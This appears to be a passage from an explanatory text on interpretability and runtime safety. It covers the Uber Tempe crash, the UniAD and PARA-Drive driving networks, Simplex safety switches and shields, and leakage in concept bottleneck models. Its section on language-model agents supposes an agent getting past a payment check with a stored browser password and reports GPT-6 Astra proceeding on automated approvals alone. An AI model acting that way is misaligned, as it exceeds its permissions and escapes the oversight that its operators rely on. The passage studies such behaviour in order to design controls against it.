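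The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
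| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all later ones) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
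| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Uber's system predicted an object's path from its previously tracked positions and a goal that depended on its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system predicted its new path without using any of its earlier positions.

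These positions contained the information the car needed. When the car was 3.9 seconds away, the woman had just entered the lane next to the car's. If she walked at 1.4 metres per second, she would cover about 5.5 metres in that time, enough to cross that 3.7-metre lane and reach the middle of the car's lane as the car arrived. A prediction module can estimate her speed from only a few past positions, but it can't tell from a single position whether she is walking or standing still.

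Even when the system kept her in one class long enough to build up a short history, it assigned her the wrong goal. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. It had no goal for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, but it never did. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing this way, and the company trained them for it.

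When the system detected the emergency, it held back braking for a second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within the system's braking limits. Uber had designed the system to soften the impact in such cases by slowing gradually rather than braking hard.

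The delay made matters worse, but removing it alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The system was limited to increasing deceleration by 5 metres per second squared each second. Braking from the start of the emergency would have reduced the speed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph, and the car would have hit the woman at about 35 mph. Far more time, 4.4 seconds, had passed between the system first detecting her and predicting that she would be in the car's way.

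### What the record explained

Because the system logged each module's conclusions, investigators could trace the failure to particular rules about what the prediction module kept and assumed. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so its fault reports would have been little help. Much of the fault lay in what the modules passed to one another while working as Uber had designed them.

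Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this version also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. Better classification may explain much of the improvement.

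The record also doesn't explain why the classifier mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Uber supplied both the data in it and a playback of the sensor readings. Investigators compared the car's recorded movements with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two agreed, but this comparison couldn't verify the classifications.

A fault in the modules does not fully explain the crash either. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its decisions to test with one operator instead of two and to switch off Volvo's emergency braking.

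If a single network had been driving, the log might have contained only sensor readings and steering and braking commands. Investigators could still have replayed the scene without the bicycle, or with better lighting, to see whether the car braked. But they would not have found a message such as "bicycle, continuing along the left lane", which anyone can see is wrong by watching the video.

### How errors grow along a pipeline

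A small error in one module can become a large one further along, even when every later module calculates correctly. Suppose perception places a pedestrian 0.3 metres too far to the left in its latest reading, and tracking estimates her speed from that position and a correct one taken half a second earlier. The error in her speed is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 metres per second. If prediction extrapolates this speed over three seconds, it adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 metres to the original error of 0.3 metres. The planner then receives a predicted position that is off by 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a lane.

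A longer history reduces these errors. If tracking compares the latest position with one from two seconds earlier, the speed error falls to 0.15 metres per second and the final error to 0.75 metres. Uber's system lost this benefit each time it dropped an object's history.

Single labels cause a different loss, because the planner can't take the other possibilities into account. Suppose a classifier gives an object a 50% chance of being a bicycle, 30% of being something unknown and 20% of being a pedestrian, but passes on only "bicycle". Suppose also that a pedestrian would step into the car's lane half the time, while a bicycle or an unknown object would stay out of it. The chance of a collision is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and slowing down has a penalty of 1, driving on has an expected penalty of 100, so the car should slow down. A planner that receives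 only the label calculates a risk of zero and drives on.

Many modules discard possibilities that fall below a confidence threshold. If a detector outputs only objects with at least 50% confidence, the planner receives no information about an object at 45%. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) lists such filtering among the main causes of information loss between separately trained modules.

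Modules can pass each other more than labels. In *Pylot* (2021), a platform for research on automated driving, each obstacle message also contains the obstacle's location and the detector's confidence. This helps, but "bicycle, 50%" still doesn't show whether the remaining 50% is a pedestrian or a plastic bag. A full list of probabilities would show this, if the numbers are reliable.

Pylot also lets developers replace a module's output with the correct answer from a simulator. If a simulated car hits a pedestrian when it relies on its own perception but stops when it receives her true position, the developers should look for the fault in perception. If it hits her both times, at least part of the fault lies in a later module. A single network with no intermediate outputs doesn't allow this test.

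### UniAD: one network with visible stages

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes UniAD, a network intended to combine joint training with readable stages. UniAD turns camera images into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. Four parts of the network detect and track road users, map the lanes, predict how the road users will move, and predict which areas of the grid will be occupied. The planner then produces a series of points for the car to follow.

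The parts communicate mostly through "queries", rows of numbers that each represent something such as a car or a lane divider. A person can't read a query, but the network can decode it into a box or a line on a screen. Hu and colleagues argue that queries reduce the effect of earlier errors because a query contains more information than a box. In principle, a query could preserve signs that an object is a pedestrian even when its most likely label is "bicycle".

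Training penalizes UniAD for errors in the intermediate tasks as well as in the final plan, which encourages its tracking queries to encode the positions of other cars. The queries can still carry other information (leakage), and nothing forces the planner to use the part that people can read.

One readable output does affect UniAD's driving directly. The planner first computes a path from the queries and the grid of features, and then adjusts it to minimise a cost:

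cost = a × (distance from the first path) + b × (closeness to occupied areas)

The weights a and b determine how far the car will move from its first path to avoid an obstacle. Closeness follows a bell curve. With a spread of one metre, an occupied cell adds about 0.40 when the path runs through it, 0.24 when the path passes one metre away and 0.05 at two metres. An engineer can therefore push the path away from an empty area by marking it as occupied. Editing the decoded lane map would not move the path, because the later parts of the network receive the queries from which the map is decoded, not the map itself.

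### Outputs that steer and outputs for display

Weng and colleagues, who work mainly at Nvidia, went further in separating the readable outputs from the driving. Their network, PARA-Drive, runs tracking, mapping, occupancy prediction and planning in parallel from the same grid of features. The planner receives none of the other modules' results, so developers can switch those modules off while the car is driving. This makes the system run nearly three times as fast.

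| System | What a person can read | Does the planner use it? | Effect of editing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's 2018 pipeline | Predicted paths of objects | Yes | The car's path can change |
| UniAD | Occupied areas | Yes, to adjust its path | The path moves away from them |
| UniAD | Decoded lane map | No | None |
| PARA-Drive | Objects, lanes and occupied areas | No | None |

Weng and colleagues write that their design doesn't compromise interpretability. That is true in the sense that the car can still show what its modules detect. If a pedestrian appears on the screen, the shared features available to the planner must contain information about her. But the planner may have stopped the car for a red light without using that information. The display can also miss a pedestrian whom the planner takes into account. A display-only output is evidence of what information the planner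 could have used, but it isn't part of the reason for the planner's decision, as an output the planner uses would be.

This difference also affects ablations. Weng and colleagues found that their parallel design needed mapping, motion prediction and occupancy prediction to reach its best planning results. These tasks shape the shared features during training, but switching their modules off afterward leaves the planner's inputs unchanged. An ablation of the mapping module will therefore show an effect on planning only if the module is removed before training.

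*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) draws a related conclusion from the work on PARA-Drive. Planning doesn't depend equally on every module before it, so developers can remove some modules to save computation while preserving driving performance. If removing a module leaves the driving unchanged, that module's output is a poor explanation of what the car did, even if the output is accurate.

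Some newer systems add explanations in words. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes DriveVLM, in which a slow vision-language model describes the scene and makes a high-level plan while a faster network handles real-time control, much as in three-layer robots. Guan and colleagues list the link between language and action as an open problem and ask whether language improves the driving itself or only the system's answers to questions about it. Changing the command while keeping the scene the same, as with the robot arm, would show whether the car follows the words at all.

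### What the modules cost

UniAD's stages need a lot of computing power. According to *TinyBEV* (2025), the network has more than 100 million parameters and can't run in real time even on high-end graphics processors. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) presents UAD, a network without UniAD's computationally demanding modules. In that paper's own comparison, UAD ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD, and its planned path led to a collision within three seconds in 0.43% of cases, against 0.71% for UniAD.

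The difference in speed is easier to trust than the difference in collisions. When Weng and colleagues retrained UniAD after its developers fixed a bug, its three-second collision rate was 0.61%. The rate fell to 0.46% when they left out the first frame of each recording, for which the network has no past images. Together, these two changes lowered UniAD's rate by almost as much as the difference between the two networks.

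Weng and colleagues found more serious problems in how researchers scored such systems. The usual scoring ignored which way the car was facing and used a coarse grid, so even the human driver's actual path counted as a collision in 0.38% of cases. With both faults corrected, UniAD's average collision rate over three seconds was 0.08%. But UniAD's scoring had also left out pedestrians, and including them raised the rate to 0.40%.

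These comparisons are also "open-loop": the network proposes a path for a recorded scene, and researchers compare it with the human driver's path. The proposed path never changes the network's next input, so the test can't show whether the car would recover from its own mistakes. Most of the recordings show a car driving straight ahead, so AD-MLP, a simple model with no perception, had an average error of only 0.56 metres from the human path, compared with 0.83 for UniAD.

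AD-MLP did much worse on the 686 recorded moments in which the car was turning or changing lanes, with a collision rate of 0.94% against 0.15% for UniAD. One would expect this of a car that can't detect its surroundings, but the rates correspond to only about six moments for AD-MLP and one for UniAD.

A closed-loop test lets the car's actions change the scene, usually in a simulator. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) points out that Hu and colleagues had not tested UniAD in this way, and *DriveTransformer* (2025) makes the same criticism of PARA-Drive. UAD does have closed-loop results, and on long simulated routes it scored 41 points higher than VAD, another network with separate stages. That suggests that a planner can manage without all of UniAD's modules. It doesn't show how their absence would affect a crash investigation, because collision rates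 and distances from a human path don't measure how long it takes to find the cause of a crash.

Experts also disagree about which way the field is moving. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, sees a gradual shift towards modular architectures and away from single end-to-end networks, which he says the automated-vehicle industry adopted very early, but he gives no figures for this trend. Guan and colleagues describe a move from traditional modular pipelines towards systems trained for the final plan. The two accounts are partly compatible, because many of the newer systems that Guan and colleagues call end-to-end still contain maps, object lists or predicted occupancy. Their survey left out proprietary systems when companies had published too little technical detail for a comparison, so it is a better guide to research than to the cars that companies operate.

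## Runtime safety layers: a simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Readable modules helped investigators explain the Tempe crash. To prevent a crash, a car may need only a small separate program that measures the distance to whatever is ahead and can apply the brakes regardless of the rest of the software's output. In this approach, called runtime assurance, engineers let a complex controller run without proving that it is safe, but give a simpler component the power to overrule it.

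The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In it, a high-performance controller does the normal work but is too complicated to verify; today it may well be a neural network. A safety controller does much less, but engineers can prove that it works. A switch passes on the first controller's commands as long as the safety controller could still recover the system, and otherwise hands control to the safety controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

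*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a simple example, sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but engineers can prove it correct. Suppose they also have a faster program that they can't verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any, and then goes through the list once to check the order. If the list is out of order or late, bubble sort sorts it instead. The output is correct no matter who or what did the fast sorting.

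Sorting is a convenient case because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. There may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct, so Simplex checks only whether the safety controller could still recover from the state the command leads to. Sha would reject any command that might lead to instability and give all others "the benefit of doubt". His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable.

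### When the switch has to act

Engineers describe the switch's task with two sets of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety constraints, and recoverable if the safety controller, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car one metre from a wall and travelling towards it at 20 metres per second is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything yet, but not a recoverable one because it can't stop in time.

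Suppose the car's safety controller can do only one thing, which is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the switch acts. For a speed v, a delay t and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s the car covers 4 metres during the delay and 40 while braking, a total of 44 metres. It needs 12 metres at 10 m/s and 96 at 30 m/s. If the obstacle is stationary, a combination of speed and distance is recoverable when the distance is at least d, the stopping distance for that speed.

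A switch set to brake at exactly 44 metres may act too late. If it checks the distance ten times a second, a car that is 44.5 metres from the obstacle at one check will be 42.5 metres away at the next. The complex controller may also be accelerating the car. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would cover 2 metres between checks, reach 20.3 m/s and then need 45.3 metres to stop, so the switch has to brake whenever a check shows the obstacle less than about 47.3 metres away. Engineers generally shrink the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and on the time between checks.

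Even if the stopping distance is calculated correctly, the guarantee fails if the car measures its distance to the obstacle wrongly. Suppose the sensor reports the obstacle as 10 metres further away than it is. If we leave out the margin for the checks, the switch acts at a reading of 44 metres, when the true distance is 34. After the delay, 30 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h. If engineers know that the error never exceeds 10 metres, they can add 10 metres to the threshold and accept earlier braking. Adding to the threshold doesn't help if the sensor misses the obstacle altogether.

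The recoverable set also depends on what engineers assume about the rest of the world. A car that kept 47 metres from everything in front of it could hardly drive in dense traffic. If engineers assume that the car ahead is also travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the car ahead needs at least 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 19 metres is enough before any margin. But if the car ahead runs into a parked lorry and stops dead, the car behind will hit it.

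### Shields for learned policies

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to the individual actions of a system that learns by trial and error. Such a learner normally finds out that an action is dangerous by trying it. A shield prevents this either by giving the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or by letting it choose freely and replacing an action only if it is unsafe.

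One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. If the learner opens the valve at 94 litres and nobody uses any water, 6 litres may flow in and fill the tank before the valve can close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because at 3 litres the users could empty the tank before the valve reopened.

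Software can work out these limits. Engineers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next", and add a rough model of the tank. The software then treats the problem as a game against an opponent who controls the water flows. A state is lost if the opponent can force an overflow or an empty tank from there, even if the tank is only 94% full. The remaining states form the recoverable set, and the shield allows every action that is certain to stay within it. For the tank, the game had 602 states and the software produced the shield in less than a second.

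In a simulation of a car learning to drive around a block, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the test. In *Seaquest*, a video game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations of the safety rules without changing the learner's performance.

A shielded learner doesn't necessarily become safe itself. If the shield replaces an unsafe action but training credits the unsafe action with the replacement's reward, the learner has no incentive to stop choosing it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe penalizing the learner instead for each unsafe choice, but this doesn't guarantee that it will stop making them. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training. Even if the system has never had an accident with the shield, the learned policy may be unsafe without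 it.

The proof also holds only if the world behaves like the model. If a fault let in 3 litres per second and the shield allowed the valve to open at 93 litres, the tank would reach 102 litres within three seconds.

### Control of a part that nobody understands

The braking calculation uses only one fact about the complex controller, the greatest acceleration it can command. It would give the same result for an excellent driver and for a network trained to hit walls. The switch uses the car's speed and distance but does not use the controller's reasons. Similarly, a shield depends on what the learner observes and does, the rules and the model of the environment, but not on how the learner works inside.

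This gives people control without interpretability. After an emergency stop, an engineer might read "20 m/s, obstacle at 46 m, brakes applied" in the switch's log and know exactly why the car stopped, but not why the network kept accelerating towards the obstacle. The network may have mistaken the obstacle for a shadow, or it may have learned to rely on the switch, and the engineer would need other methods to find out which. PARA-Drive has the opposite combination, since its display shows what the network detects but doesn't affect the driving.

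In some designs, even the safety controller can be opaque. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that this controller is safe, though the component that does the checking must still be correct. In one case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoid collisions, even though the networks occasionally produce unsafe commands.

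### What the guarantee depends on

Engineers have to be able to define the danger by something the switch can measure, such as a distance or a water level. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this the main drawback of shields, and they see no way to avoid supplying at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

The switch also needs reliable measurements. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield read the exact oxygen level and depth from the simulator. A real submarine would not have such perfect information. In Tempe, if a separate switch had relied on the paths Uber's system predicted, it would also have acted too late.

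A runtime safety layer needs a safe fallback, but the fallback can be much less capable than the system it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A car's fallback can often be to stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a different one. Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, uses a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

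Finally, every command to the machine must pass through the switch, and the switch has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the safety controller or the switch, the guarantee no longer holds. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts both on a separate chip. The switch in this version monitors the machine and also checks the computer for signs of intrusion.

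### A neural network in a corridor

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested Simplex with neural networks on two physical machines, one of which was a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. They estimated which states a simple controller could recover from and calculated an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of this set. The simple controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when the index falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. After a strong push, the network drove the pendulum towards instability, and the simple controller brought it back.

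Strictly, the switch should have used the predicted next state, because a single bad command could move the pendulum from inside the recoverable set to a state from which it could not recover. Nesti and colleagues omitted the prediction to save computing time. They argued that their estimate of the set was cautious and reported that the problem never occurred in their experiments. The result is therefore good test evidence, but not a proof.

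The other machine was a small rover that drove itself along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its network ran in one isolated part of the computer, with access to the internet and a camera. The switch and the safety controller ran in another part, the only one with access to the motors and the lidar. As an obstacle got closer, the safety controller limited the rover's speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment and checked that the rover could stop in front of a wall from about 3 m/s, its top speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between two lidar scans.

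They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 m/s. The rover swerved more than before, but the safety controller slowed it near the walls, and it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. The attack also exposed a weakness in the design. The researchers had kept the safety distances at the sides short, because longer ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by noting that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. So their safety argument relied in part on a limit within the component they had declared untrustworthy, and the attack removed that limit. The tests are demonstrations and don't give a failure rate over many runs.

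The main drawback of such a layer in operation is that it sometimes intervenes needlessly, and a better estimate of the recoverable set makes this less frequent. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2026) studies a wheeled robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Whether the robot can recover from a given position and heading depends on the path's curvature. Before the robot drove, the researchers divided all positions and headings into small cells. For each cell and range of curvature, they calculated whether a simple path-following controller would bring the robot back from every point in the cell without exceeding the one-metre limit.

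During the drive, the switch uses only the results for the curvature just ahead, so its recoverable set is larger than one that has to hold for every possible bend. The robot also has several safety controllers with different settings, and the learned controller keeps control as long as any of them could rescue the robot. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands. Jäger and colleagues report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults and that the layer protected a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. In a simulation that followed their equations exactly, the switch had to predict only one step ahead. Real robots don't follow the equations exactly, so the researchers used a more realistic simulator to find how many steps ahead it had to predict, then checked the answer on the physical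 robot.

### Limits on what a language-model agent can do

Researchers have begun to extend runtime assurance from preventing collisions to completing longer tasks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to complete its mission, which includes reaching its checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its remaining budget. For example, a detour may avoid collisions but use up the fuel needed to reach the last checkpoint.

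The Lisbon assistant can run into the same problem. Suppose it buys a non-refundable flight for 400 euros when the cheapest hotel costs 250. It is still under its limit of 600 euros, but the whole trip will now cost at least 650. A check that looks at each payment separately would miss this, just as a limit of 100 euros per payment would allow twenty payments of 60. The check has to consider the state after the payment, including the cost of everything the assistant still has to buy.

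For plans with precise requirements, developers can use a solver, a program that finds or checks values that satisfy formal constraints. It can confirm that the flight lands before the hotel's reception closes and that the total is at most 600 euros. As with Sha's sorting program, the check doesn't depend on how the language model came up with the plan. But if the model also translated the user's request into constraints and wrote "March" where the user said "May", the solver will accept a trip in the wrong month.

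Permission checks work best for actions with a fixed meaning, such as paying or deleting. The agent must also be unable to take these actions without passing a check. An agent that can run its own code might bypass a payment check by using a password stored in the browser, so only the checker should have the password. The checker also has to verify who gave an approval, since GPT-6 Astra sometimes went ahead in tests after receiving only automated messages.

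Harm done through text is much harder to specify. Sha gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, but the pump can still enforce a maximum dose per hour. There is no equivalent limit for the content of an email. A rule can restrict who receives the email, but deciding whether it misleads a customer takes judgment. Developers might use a second language model for this, but then the overseer is no longer simple or verified. If it is the same model as the agent, it may also miss the same problems.

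When developers can't specify harm in advance, they can try to keep actions reversible. Here, a recoverable state is one from which a simple routine can undo what the agent did. For example, the system could move deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty, or hold outgoing emails for ten minutes. These measures protect against mistakes that someone notices in time. They don't help once a copy of a confidential file has left the company, because the routine can't retrieve it.

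Stopping the agent isn't always a safe fallback. If it is halfway through moving customer records from one database to another, a sudden stop may leave both incomplete, so the safety layer also needs a tested way to finish or reverse the move. Unlike older automation, agents can put together new sequences of actions, so engineers can't prepare a fallback for each one. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and found that developers in all four fields had made little use of formal verification and runtime monitoring.

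## Concept bottleneck models: a layer made of human concepts

A concept bottleneck model is meant to make a neural network itself understandable, whereas a runtime safety layer can stop a network that nobody understands. The model routes its computation through a row of values that stand for named human concepts. For instance, a network for identifying birds first estimates whether the bird has a brown wing or a hooked beak, then predicts the species from these estimates alone. The values are still neurons, but designers have assigned each one a concept to represent, so the row serves as an interface between the two parts of the network.

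Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. They resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept. The part of the network before this layer, g, turns an input x, such as a photograph, into a list of concept values, c = g(x). The part after it, f, turns the list into an answer, y = f(c). Because f receives only this list, a person can read all of its input and can also change an entry. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a flaw in the X-ray for a bone spur, she can correct that value and the model will recalculate the severity of the arthritis.

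### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires examples that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the right answer. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. f first receives g's estimates when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's estimates, so f can adapt to g's usual mistakes.
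- In joint training, both parts learn together and minimise a combined loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures the error in the answer, and the concept loss adds up the errors in the predicted concepts. λ is the weight on the concept loss. At λ = 0, training is purely end-to-end, and at very large values it approaches sequential training.

The researchers tried the methods on two tasks. One was to grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 X-rays and ten features that radiologists themselves use for grading. The other was to tell apart 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes. The error for knees in this table is the root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight:

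| Model | Error in knee grade | Bird species correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 82.5% |

The concept layer did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-ray task, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the standard network. On the bird task, the layer lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. Joint training recovered most of that loss because it could adjust the concepts to suit the task.

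The bird models did make fewer errors than a standard network when the backgrounds changed. In a further test, Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training and a different kind for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint model 48.2%. Attributes such as wing colour occur in many species, and therefore in front of many backgrounds, so the background is a less useful clue to an attribute than to a species.

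To test corrections, the researchers replaced estimated concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so the test simulated an expert who always agrees with the dataset. When the researchers replaced all ten concepts, the independent model did best, as one would expect, since its second part had learned from true values.

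Corrections did not improve the joint bird model, the most accurate of the three. A joint knee model trained with λ = 0.01 instead of 1 became slightly worse when it received the true concepts. This should not happen if the concept values represent the concepts they are named after.

### How a score becomes a code

The likely culprit is leakage, which is possible because g usually passes on scores between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose that a sparrow and a wren have the same entries on the list of attributes, including a brown wing. From the true entries, f could only guess between them. In joint training, a code can develop as follows:

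1. g happens to give the sparrow a score of 0.51 for "brown wing" and the wren 0.58. Both scores are above 0.5, so both mean yes, and both are correct.
2. f picks up the difference and treats 0.51 as a sign of a sparrow and 0.58 as a sign of a wren.
3. The answers improve, so training strengthens the difference in both parts.

This code lowers the combined loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the sparrow's score from 0.58 to 0.51 adds ln(0.58/0.51), or about 0.13, to the concept loss for each sparrow. If half the birds are sparrows, that averages 0.064 per bird. The task loss falls by up to ln 2, or 0.69 per bird, because f no longer predicts at chance. At λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, the weighted concept loss rises by only 0.0006 per bird. Even at λ = 1, the reduction in task loss can be more than ten times the increase in concept loss.

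Concept scores can also hold many such codes. A score rounded to two decimals has 50 values that count as yes, so two concepts could distinguish 2,500 cases even when both are marked yes, far more than the 200 species. Messages in words can also acquire private meanings, as with language drift in the Autonomous Cognitive Entity, but a reader might notice the odd phrasing.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term "task leakage" for cases where a concept's value carries information about the answer that the concept itself doesn't contain, as in the sparrow code. In inter-concept leakage, the value for "brown wing" carries information about another concept, such as beak shape.

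Leakage makes an explanation incomplete in a way the reader can't detect. The model outputs "brown wing: yes" for both birds, which is true, but its answer depends on the second decimal place. Leakage also makes corrections risky. If a birder who is certain about the wing changes the sparrow's 0.51 to 1, the value f receives moves further towards "wren", and a right answer may become wrong.

### Catching the extra information

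Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by cutting the list of knee concepts to one. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. For the tenth concept, this predictor had an error of 0.80. The independent and sequential models had similar errors of 0.79 and 0.75, but the joint model's error was only 0.44, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts, so its single concept value evidently carried much more information than the concept it was named for.

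The same researchers mapped which parts of a photograph most affected each concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. Independently trained models showed the same pattern. The researchers cautioned that such maps may be unsuitable for these networks. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities* instead changed parts of the input that should be irrelevant to a concept, and found that many concept predictors responded anyway. This problem is separate from leakage, because "leg color" may measure something about the whole bird even if nothing downstream uses a hidden code. This supports Wentworth's point that a variable's name doesn't show what it represents.

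Leakage can occur even when the parts are trained one after the other, which gives g no reason to learn anything about the final task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always no, and a model limited to true values would get 50% right. A model trained sequentially on the scores got 69%.

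The scores are informative because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else. A nine, for example, may look more like a four than a zero does, so a slightly higher score for "is a four" is weak evidence that the digit is odd. f can use this information even if g wasn't trained to encode it.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random planes dividing the data. A model given the scores from 100 of these planes told odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy. Good results from a concept bottleneck are therefore weak evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

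Mahinpei and colleagues also built a toy task in which the right answer is yes if at least two of three hidden numbers are positive, and gave the model concepts for only two of them. If those two are both positive or both negative, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends on the third number and the model has to guess, so accuracy from the true concepts can't exceed 75%. They put the limit at about 83%, which is too high. Their jointly trained models exceeded 90%.

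*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this surplus, the accuracy above the best possible with true concepts. By that measure, the toy models leaked at least 15 percentage points. The measure can miss leakage when g makes many mistakes. In Margeloiu's experiment, the error with all ten true knee concepts was 0.16, so a joint model with an error of 0.42 shows no surplus however much its scores leak. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much the scores reveal about the answer once their yes-or-no versions are known, which doesn't require the model to exceed the best accuracy possible with true concepts.

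### The same attributes, ten points more accuracy

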